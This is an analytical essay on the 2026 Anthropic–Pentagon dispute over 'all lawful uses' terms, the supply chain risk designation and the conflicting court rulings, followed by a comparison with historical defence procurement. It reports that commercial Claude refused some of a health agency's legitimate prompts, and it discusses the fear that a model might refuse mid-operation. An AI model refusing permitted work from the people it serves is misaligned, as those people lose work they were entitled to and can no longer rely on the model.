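The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the two sides mostly agreed on the facts Judge Rita Lin set out in it. In 2024, US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which can answer questions, write code and operate other software. The Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, from March 2025 and used it through other companies' platforms. That July, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office gave Anthropic a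 two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Military users agreed to a looser Anthropic usage policy than other customers. By January 2026 the policy let them analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

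In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

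Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording through the winter. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

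Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A day later Michael sent Amodei another draft contract and wrote that they were "very close", but no agreement followed.

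### What the clause changes, and what it leaves alone

Anthropic limits what people do with the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow certain values, which can make it refuse a request. It runs separate software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes. It also has a usage policy, in which the customer promises not to use Claude for certain things.

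An "all lawful uses" clause changes only the contract, so a model that has learned to refuse some kind of request will still refuse it after both sides sign. A customer can also break a contract's limits without the model refusing anything. Lin found that the military usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model is running on a classified system, the company can't alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but the software can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores.

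In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The episode did not involve weapons, but it later became important in court.

A buyer who wants a model that doesn't refuse therefore has to test for refusals, as the navy would test the approval button on its gun. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before operational use. As with the trials of the gun's crews, 299 prompts without a refusal would point to a refusal rate below 1 percent. But that holds only for prompts like those in the test, and the prompts that matter most in a war may be ones nobody thought to include.

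### Why the Pentagon wants no limits beyond the law

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* presents the issue as one of accountability. Voters can remove a president who uses the military badly, and Congress can change the law, but the public has no vote on a company's usage policy. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, and argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

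Restrictions that look clear in a contract can also be hard to apply. Suppose Claude identified targets for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it. The Pentagon might call this supervised defence of a crewed ship, while Anthropic might call it lethal autonomous warfare. An "all lawful uses" clause lets the Pentagon decide, whereas Anthropic's terms give the company a say, and the two might not resolve their disagreement before the gun is needed.

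Michael told the court that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, a crew with seconds to respond would not have time for a phone call.

The Pentagon also worries that Claude might fail to do its task partway through an operation that an officer has planned around it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing in Washington.

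But that argument applies to every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The argument is a good reason to test them all, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. To explain that, the Pentagon has to show that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to build its own limits into a military model.

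### Why Anthropic kept two restrictions

On weapons, Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. A developer is in a good position to judge this because it has seen how the model behaves in training and testing. Patriot's uncorrected errors in classifying targets give his argument some support.

Amodei argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Much of people's protection has come from the labor that surveillance requires. If an analyst needs an hour to assemble a profile of one person from records the government may lawfully use, profiling about 340 million Americans would take some 170,000 analysts a full year. A model might do the same work with little human labor and without breaking any law, so permitting "all lawful uses" would allow it.

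Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He was therefore claiming the right to decide what Anthropic sells, but not to stop the Pentagon from buying an autonomous weapon elsewhere.

That offer also limits what the restriction can achieve. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with a less reliable, unrestricted model, people have less protection than before. Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee much protection either, as Patriot's crews showed. Amodei was also asking the Pentagon to trust his company's judgement of its own product, and Lin's summary of his emails includes his reasons but no error rates that an outsider could check.

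### Why two courts disagreed

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
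| Does the risk have to involve bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the notice fair? | No, it should have come before the penalty | Yes, Anthropic learned the reasons promptly and could contest them |

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Congress had meant secret attacks, such as hidden code, and that a company openly insisting on a contract term is quite different. She also found that the Pentagon had not followed its own safeguards. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the four-page assessment instead. The record contained no explanation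 of why a milder measure would not be enough.

The majority in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, though they didn't dispute that section 3252 does, or that Anthropic had none.

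A software supplier might openly program the ship's gun never to fire at a certain kind of target. On Lin's reading of section 3252, this isn't sabotage, because the navy knows about the restriction and can buy another gun. But on the majority's reading of the 2018 law, the navy can exclude the supplier because the gun might not fire when the navy needs it to, whatever the supplier intended.

The two rulings are compatible on this question, but they differ on what Anthropic could do to its models. MeriTalk reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail to engage. The judges cited the refusals at the health agency and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

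Lin had considered the same two episodes and thought they proved little. The refusals involved the commercial model, and Anthropic had resolved them. The dispute over the operation amounted to a question one Anthropic executive had asked a contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority still upheld the designation, reasoning that it was enough that the company trains the model and could, in theory, supply updates. Concern about future versions is reasonable because testers could miss a rare refusal. But the Pentagon decides whether to install each new version, so it could also have protected itself by declining updates.

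The courts' disagreement over motive is harder to resolve because the evidence supports both answers. Hegseth had threatened the penalties only if Anthropic refused a contract term, which supports the majority's answer. But the government later told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and she took this as conceding that accepting the terms on 27 February wouldn't have spared the company. Hegseth's announcement that day also dwelt on the company's "arrogance" and ideology. It forbade even business that had nothing to do with the military, which a worry about unreliable software doesn't require.

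Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, warning that contractors would now have to accept a secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. She argued that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

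On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, Law360, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

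### A small customer with a long reach

Anthropic put its revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at more than $47 billion in May 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the entire $200 million evenly over two years, it would have paid $100 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of that run rate. Even with a tenth of that revenue, the share would have been only about 2 percent.

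The Pentagon spent far too little on Claude to be a dominant buyer, just as it had become a minor customer for ordinary computer chips by the late 1970s. Excluding Anthropic gave it more influence than its spending did, because many of Anthropic's other customers also sell to the Pentagon, and some depend on it.

Suppose an aircraft parts maker earns $500 million a year from defence contracts and spends $2 million on Claude. If it has to choose between them, it will give up Claude, even if a replacement costs twice as much. If a hundred such firms did the same, Anthropic would lose $200 million a year, twice what the Pentagon would have paid it. The strength of the threat therefore depends on how much contractors need the Pentagon's business, whether or not Anthropic needs it.

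How many customers face that choice depends on which ban applies to them.

| Measure | Whom it covered | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Lin held it to be unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any firm doing business with the military, even on civilian work | The government conceded that no statute allowed it, and Lin ruled it unlawful |
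| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers and subcontractors for national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| 2018 law designation | Suppliers and subcontractors on Pentagon contracts | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

Under the surviving designation, the parts maker could probably keep using Claude for its civilian customers. Steptoe found in October that the Pentagon still hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. But the Pentagon had suggested that firms must keep Claude out of some systems even when they aren't using it for a defence contract, which may go beyond what the law allows.

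Customers reacted before anyone had settled these questions. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Law firms warned clients that contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. A cautious company may well drop a product after a warning like that, even if a court later rules that it didn't have to.

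Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means $2 billion, the loss would be 20 times the yearly value of the July 2025 agreement, but only about 4 percent of the May run rate. The estimate is the company's own, though Lin noted that the government hadn't rebutted it. Anthropic also assumed that the ban on all commercial dealings would remain in force, which it did not.

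Investors seem to have decided that Anthropic could withstand the exclusion. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company listed its shares on 19 November, eight weeks after losing in Washington, and raised $81.3 billion. That is about 400 times the maximum the Pentagon had agreed to pay the company.

The government's own suppliers bore some of the harm. Trade associations told Lin that members had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and faced rebuilding products that contained Claude. Members also feared that the same could happen to them without warning. That fear may give the Pentagon more influence over the terms other companies offer, but it could also make some companies less willing to sell to the Pentagon.

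### The terms other AI companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and any other company signing a new one should face the same clause. But the order shows only what the Pentagon asks for, and a company may have negotiated additional terms.

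OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that a news site later published, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just won the business, so his description isn't neutral evidence of what the deal contained.

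A safety layer could be compatible with an "all lawful uses" clause, because the clause governs what the customer may do and the layer affects what the software will do. For example, one supplier might sign the clause but add a filter that blocks any request to choose a target without a named officer. The contract would allow the customer to make that request, but the software would not answer it. Another supplier might ban such requests in its contract but deliver a model with no filter, so the customer could still get an answer by breaching the contract. If the Pentagon mainly fears a failure during an operation, it should worry more about the first supplier, even though that supplier accepted its terms.

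Employees sometimes disagreed with their companies' management. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the court's docket, lists a brief in support of Anthropic by OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. The brief is evidence of concern inside both companies, but not of what either company had agreed to.

Hegseth's clause applies only to the Pentagon. Civilian agencies that dropped Claude in February and March were following Trump's order against a single supplier, not a common contract clause. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. But the 2018 law gives other agencies similar power to exclude suppliers. If the Washington ruling stands, a civilian agency that wants "all lawful uses" could cite what happened to Anthropic without waiting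 for a government-wide rule.

### What the Pentagon obtained

The Pentagon got much of what it wanted on contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions during the negotiations, before anyone threatened it with a designation. After January the Pentagon also had a standard clause for every new AI contract. But it never got Anthropic to give up the last two restrictions, even under threat of exclusion.

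It is less clear how far the Pentagon changed its suppliers. Its chief information officer gave offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. According to Clearinghouse, the Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company, though the government told Lin that Anthropic hadn't yet lost its federal contracts. The military apparently kept using Claude for some time. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

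Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities or in its supply chain. He also said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Either restriction would be much broader than the ban on lethal autonomous warfare in Lin's account. He may have been describing earlier terms, or the two sides may read the remaining restrictions very differently.

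Other parts of the government moved closer to Anthropic in the same months. In April the company announced a programme to use Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding security flaws in software, to defend against cyberattacks. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it. A buyer that needs a product this much has trouble excluding its maker completely.

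There is little sign that the dispute changed any model. The Pentagon had already obtained a version of Claude for its own work, a different usage policy, and monitoring software that couldn't interfere, all through ordinary dealings with a willing supplier. Excluding Anthropic gives the company no reason to train a military model differently unless it hopes to return as a supplier. It also gives the Pentagon no way to find out whether the models that replaced Claude can be trusted to choose targets without a person.

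## How far the historical cases apply to AI

People who expect the Pentagon to shape AI often argue from what it bought before. They reason that a buyer with certain powers determined a feature of an earlier product, and that a government has similar powers over AI, so it can determine a similar feature of AI, such as a step at which a person has to approve what the machine does.

An argument from the historical cases to AI can fail in several ways. The earlier buyer may not have caused the product feature in question, or may have succeeded where most such buyers fail. The earlier buyer's powers and the AI buyer's may be similar only in name, since spending $100 million a year gives a buyer far more influence over a small toolmaker than over a company with revenue in the tens of billions. Even with the same powers, a buyer may get a different result when the supplier can change the product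 every few months.

### The purchases that historians write about

Historians tend to study purchases that had striking results. The Air Force's order for numerically controlled machine tools became famous partly because factories worldwide later adopted the method. A buyer who asks for something suppliers were about to build anyway also gets it, but historians then have no visible influence to study.

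Researchers select on the outcome when they choose cases by their outcomes and then look for the cause. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes (1990) warned her fellow political scientists about this habit. She retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies on cases picked without regard to the outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time.

Suppose a government tries to set a design 100 times and pays for early development in 80 of those attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds with or without early money, there will be eight successes with it and two without. A historian who studies only the ten successes will find that 80 percent had early money and may well conclude that it works. The historian could correct this mistake by also counting the 72 failures that had early money, but only if someone had recorded them.

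AI has its own history of early military funding, which is rarely discussed alongside that of machine tools. Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), recounts how the Pentagon's research agency, founded in 1958, paid for much of the early AI research at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Much of that research used formal symbolic reasoning. Progress stalled by the early 1970s, and governments cut their funding after a series of scathing reports. The models the Pentagon buys now are neural networks developed by private companies. Its early funding evidently didn't let it determine their design, but it had hardly tried to, since its grants came largely without conditions.

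To show that a buyer determined a feature, one must also identify a plausible alternative, a design that somebody could have built at the time and that other customers might have wanted. Record-playback and the Specialmatic were alternatives for machining simple parts, but there was none for parts that needed five axes. Michigan's proposal was an alternative to SAGE. Where there was no alternative, the buyer may simply have ordered the only design available.

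With AI models, the effect of government buyers is easier to estimate than usual because the supplier sells a similar product to other customers. A researcher with access to both Claude Gov and the commercial version of Claude could give them the same thousand requests and count how often each refuses. The difference would be a fair measure of what government customers obtained, although it would miss any changes Anthropic had made to both.

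The warning about selecting cases by outcome has its own problems. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that scholars sometimes get stuck in disagreements over what the outcome is and which cases belong in the comparison. Ada, for example, succeeded if the outcome is use in weapons but failed if it is use in business. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* goes further and argues that political scientists should reconsider the rule against selecting on the outcome. It discusses settings in which researchers must do substantial work just to learn the outcome. Noble was in that position when he went into factories to find out who edited the programs.

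A few well-documented cases can show how a buyer made a feature last, but not how often buyers succeed, and a prediction about AI requires a rough estimate of that frequency. A researcher could get one by taking every AI contract an agency signed in a single year, including the unremarkable ones, noting which required a person to approve the system's decisions, and checking five years later which systems still needed that approval.

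### Likenesses and differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May advised officials to list the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one before relying on the comparison. Listing both makes the differences harder to overlook.

Machine tools and AI have a good deal in common. In both cases, engineers knew much more than officials about what the technology could do, so they could influence what the government asked for. The government wanted performance for its own work, while private employers wanted the technology for other purposes. An employer who buys an AI system can also decide how much of the system its staff may change or overrule, as managers did with machine tools at Lynn and Kongsberg.

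The differences are easier to see with several cases side by side. The entry for AI uses the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic.

| Case | Buyer's share of sales | When the buyer acted | Changing the product after sale | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Most early orders | Before a civilian market existed | Hard until microprocessors arrived | Complex parts, and work that could move between plants |
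| SAGE | All | Before anyone had built such a system | Slow and expensive | Defence against bombers |
| Ada | Large in defence, small elsewhere | After rival languages were in use | Expensive, because of the code already written | One language that others could maintain |
| Nuclear locks | All | After the weapons were in Europe | New equipment for the lock, but only an order to share the code | Presidential control |
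| Commercial AI models | About 0.2 percent | After a civilian market existed | Fairly easy for the supplier | No limits beyond the law |

Nuclear locks are the only older case in the table in which the buyer mainly wanted to decide who could use the product. That buyer was also the only customer, so the case offers little guidance on what happens when a buyer with the same aim has a tiny share of the market.

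Two cases outside the table, the Clipper chip and the higher classes of the Orange Book, are closer to commercial AI in this respect. In both, the government tried to change who makes a decision in a market it no longer dominated, and most other customers declined to go along. But Clipper was of little use to the police unless the public bought it, whereas the Pentagon wants a model for its own work without the supplier's limits and doesn't need anyone else to adopt one.

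This makes the older failures more relevant to people who hope instead that government purchases will spread approval steps to private companies. They face the same difficulty as Clipper's backers unless those companies want the approval step too.

### One model, many customers

An AI company can spread the cost of training a large model over all its customers. If it changes the shared model to please one of them, the others get the change as well, and some may leave.

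Write *s* for the government's share of the company's revenue, and *d* for the fraction of its other revenue that the change would drive away. Refusing costs the company *s*. Agreeing costs it *d*(1 − *s*). Agreeing is therefore cheaper only if

*d* < *s*/(1 − *s*).

A government that provides half of a company's revenue can demand almost anything, because the company would keep more revenue by complying than by refusing, even if nearly all its other customers left in response. At a share of 20 percent, the company can afford to lose up to a quarter of its other revenue. The Pentagon provides 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic can afford to lose only about one dollar in 500 of the rest. Anthropic could lose more if the Pentagon threatens exclusion, since contractors may leave too. If exclusion would cost it $2 billion out of $47 billion, it could afford to lose a little over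 4 percent of its other revenue to avoid that. This calculation leaves out costs and reputation, but it suggests how little a small customer can demand.

A company can avoid this problem by making a separate version for the government. If that version costs $10 million a year to maintain and brings in $100 million, the company will make it even if the government is a minor customer. This may be part of the reason the Pentagon got Claude Gov while other customers kept the ordinary Claude. A small buyer can therefore get much of what it wants with almost no effect on other customers.

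Sharing a model can also work in the buyer's favour. If a government persuaded a company to change the version that everyone uses, the change would reach all the company's customers at once, whereas numerical control took decades to reach small shops.

### Features that change with an update

In Arthur's model of lock-in, each customer chooses a design once and keeps it. Buyers of reactors and milling machines roughly do this. But an AI company can replace an AI model within months, and the new one may behave differently in unintended ways.

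Suppose an agency buys a model that reliably asks a person before it sends an order, and never tests for this behavior again. If each new version has a 90 percent chance of keeping the behavior, the chance that it survives seven versions is 0.9^7, or about 48 percent. An agency that tests every version will catch the loss, but its control then comes much more from testing, which it has to keep paying for, than from having been an early customer.

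Updates also let a buyer add requirements late, which was rarely possible with hardware, so missing the initial design stage matters less. The navy in the earlier example had to think about its operators' time before it chose a radar, but an agency that forgot to ask for an approval step in this year's model can ask for one in next year's.

Lock-in persists, however. Companies that build products on a particular model may find it expensive to switch, as the Pentagon did with its old Ada code, because the software around the model may be hard to replace even if the model is not.

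### The software around the model

A language model takes in text or images and produces an answer or a proposed action. Other programs control what information it receives, which tools it can operate, and what a person sees before the system acts. An approval step is usually part of those programs.

When a model proposes forty targets, one program might show an officer each target separately, with the image, the reasons it was proposed and any sign of civilians nearby. Another might list all forty names above a single "approve" button. The model is the same in both, but the officer has effective control only in the first, and only if there is time to examine each target.

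A military buyer has far more influence over this layer than over the model, because a contractor often builds the layer for that buyer alone. Ordering it is much like ordering the consoles for SAGE. The methods for writing and testing a requirement for the ship's gun apply here with few changes, and the buyer can use them without the model company's cooperation.

The same influence lets a buyer remove people from decisions. A contractor's program could pass the model's answers straight to a weapon, and a usage policy alone wouldn't prevent it. The model might refuse, but only if the request showed what the answer was for.

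Control over the surrounding software has limits too. If a model produces convincing but mistaken reasons for classifying a truck as hostile, a better screen will present them more clearly. Like Patriot's crews, the officer also needs evidence from another source.

### Custom weapons are closer to the old cases

Most of these differences shrink when a government orders a weapon of its own. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the Pentagon normally does this. The Pentagon identifies something its forces can't do, works out what kind of system would do it, and asks companies to compete for the contract. It sets the capabilities and performance levels and refines them during the work. At DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, programme managers are also expected to influence a project's technical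 direction.

Those powers are close to the ones the Air Force had over machine tools and SAGE. An armed drone with its own target-recognition software also has few possible customers and may stay in service for decades. The history of Patriot is a fairly direct guide for a weapon like that, and the hard part will probably be keeping an approval step meaningful once the weapon is in use.

Custom weapons may increasingly contain general models. If a commercial model is much better at recognising vehicles than anything a defence contractor can train, the military will want it in its drones. The military would then control the drone's casing, radio and operator's screen, while a company with millions of other customers would control how the drone tells a truck from an ambulance. The military could freeze one version of the model and test it thoroughly, but it would then fall behind newer versions.

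General models could also come to resemble the historical cases. A government might pay for a model trained on classified data, or for chips that no civilian needs, which would make it the first customer again. The historical comparison should therefore probably be made separately for each part of AI. It applies well to parts that only a government wants and pays for, but poorly to parts it shares with everyone.

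### What other writers take from this history

Writers on AI disagree about how large a customer the government is. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, call the US military the "world's largest single customer" and cite its annual budget of $916 billion. Leung describes the state as a minor customer of the big technology companies, and cites a government report that Pentagon contracts made up less than 2 percent of the most innovative American firms' revenue in 2016.

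Both can be right because they use different denominators. The $916 billion measures how much the Pentagon can spend, including on soldiers, fuel and aircraft carriers. The yearly value of Anthropic's agreement was about one nine-thousandth of that budget. What a supplier will change, however, depends on how much of its own revenue is at risk. The Pentagon could spend far more on AI if it chose to, so the larger figure is worth taking seriously as a measure of potential.

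Tomei and colleagues present procurement as one of four ways for markets to govern AI, along with insurance, auditing and investors' checks. Their main historical example is Apollo. They argue that NASA's strict purchasing rules led to advances in fields such as microelectronics and software, which civilian industry later adopted. The history of integrated circuits gives this some support. But they describe NASA's framework as resting on the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which can't explain what Apollo achieved because it took effect only in 1984, twelve years after the last Moon landing. The selection problem also applies fully to Apollo, since it is a well-known success.

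The paper also compares AI procurement to the US process for clearing new medical devices. A regulator runs that process, though, so it shows little about what a buyer can demand. The paper's more modest proposals are more convincing. One is that AI companies disclose information in a standard form, which would help a purchasing office write a requirement it can test. The paper also acknowledges that the cost of complying with military rules can keep smaller firms out.

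Leung chose her cases more carefully. She rated seven technologies on their economic value, their importance to security and the breadth of their uses, then studied the three that scored highest overall: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She didn't choose them by whether the government got its way, which avoids the worst form of the problem. But she required each technology to have matured into an industry, which excludes those that failed early. She also left out microprocessors, which she rated low on security, and nuclear technology, which she rated low on breadth. Those two would have made a useful comparison for a study of buyers, because the government lost its hold on chips but kept it on nuclear weapons.

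Her subject is the politics among governments, companies and researchers, so she doesn't predict which decisions a machine will leave to people. In 2019 she predicted that AI companies would come under more pressure to serve national security, that some would face public criticism over it, and that others would sell to the government with little friction. The events of 2026 fit this quite well, but a forecast that allows for both conflict and easy sales is hard to get wrong. Her prediction that researchers would lose political influence is more informative because it could more easily have proved wrong. Employees of OpenAI and Google did support Anthropic in court, but there is no sign that this changed their own companies' terms.

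Fischer and colleagues are the most cautious about applying the past to AI. They explain why many of the government's tools, which date from the Cold War, may work less well on AI. Companies now lead the research, and can sue or move abroad. The leading countries trade with one another far more than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and AI researchers are used to publishing openly. The federal share of American research spending fell from 65 percent in 1960 to 24 percent in 2016. The Pentagon was once a key customer for chips but came to buy less than 1 percent of them.

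Their review ranks ten tools by how likely the government is to use them on AI for national security. The ten do not include excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk, although both laws that Hegseth later relied on already existed. They said their list was incomplete, and they left government purchasing power and federal contract requirements for later research.

They thought the government was unlikely to use the Defense Production Act on AI unless security concerns rose substantially, and found it hard to imagine how the act's powers over supply would apply to software. Five years later, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act but chose to exclude the company instead, so it is still unknown whether using the act would have worked.
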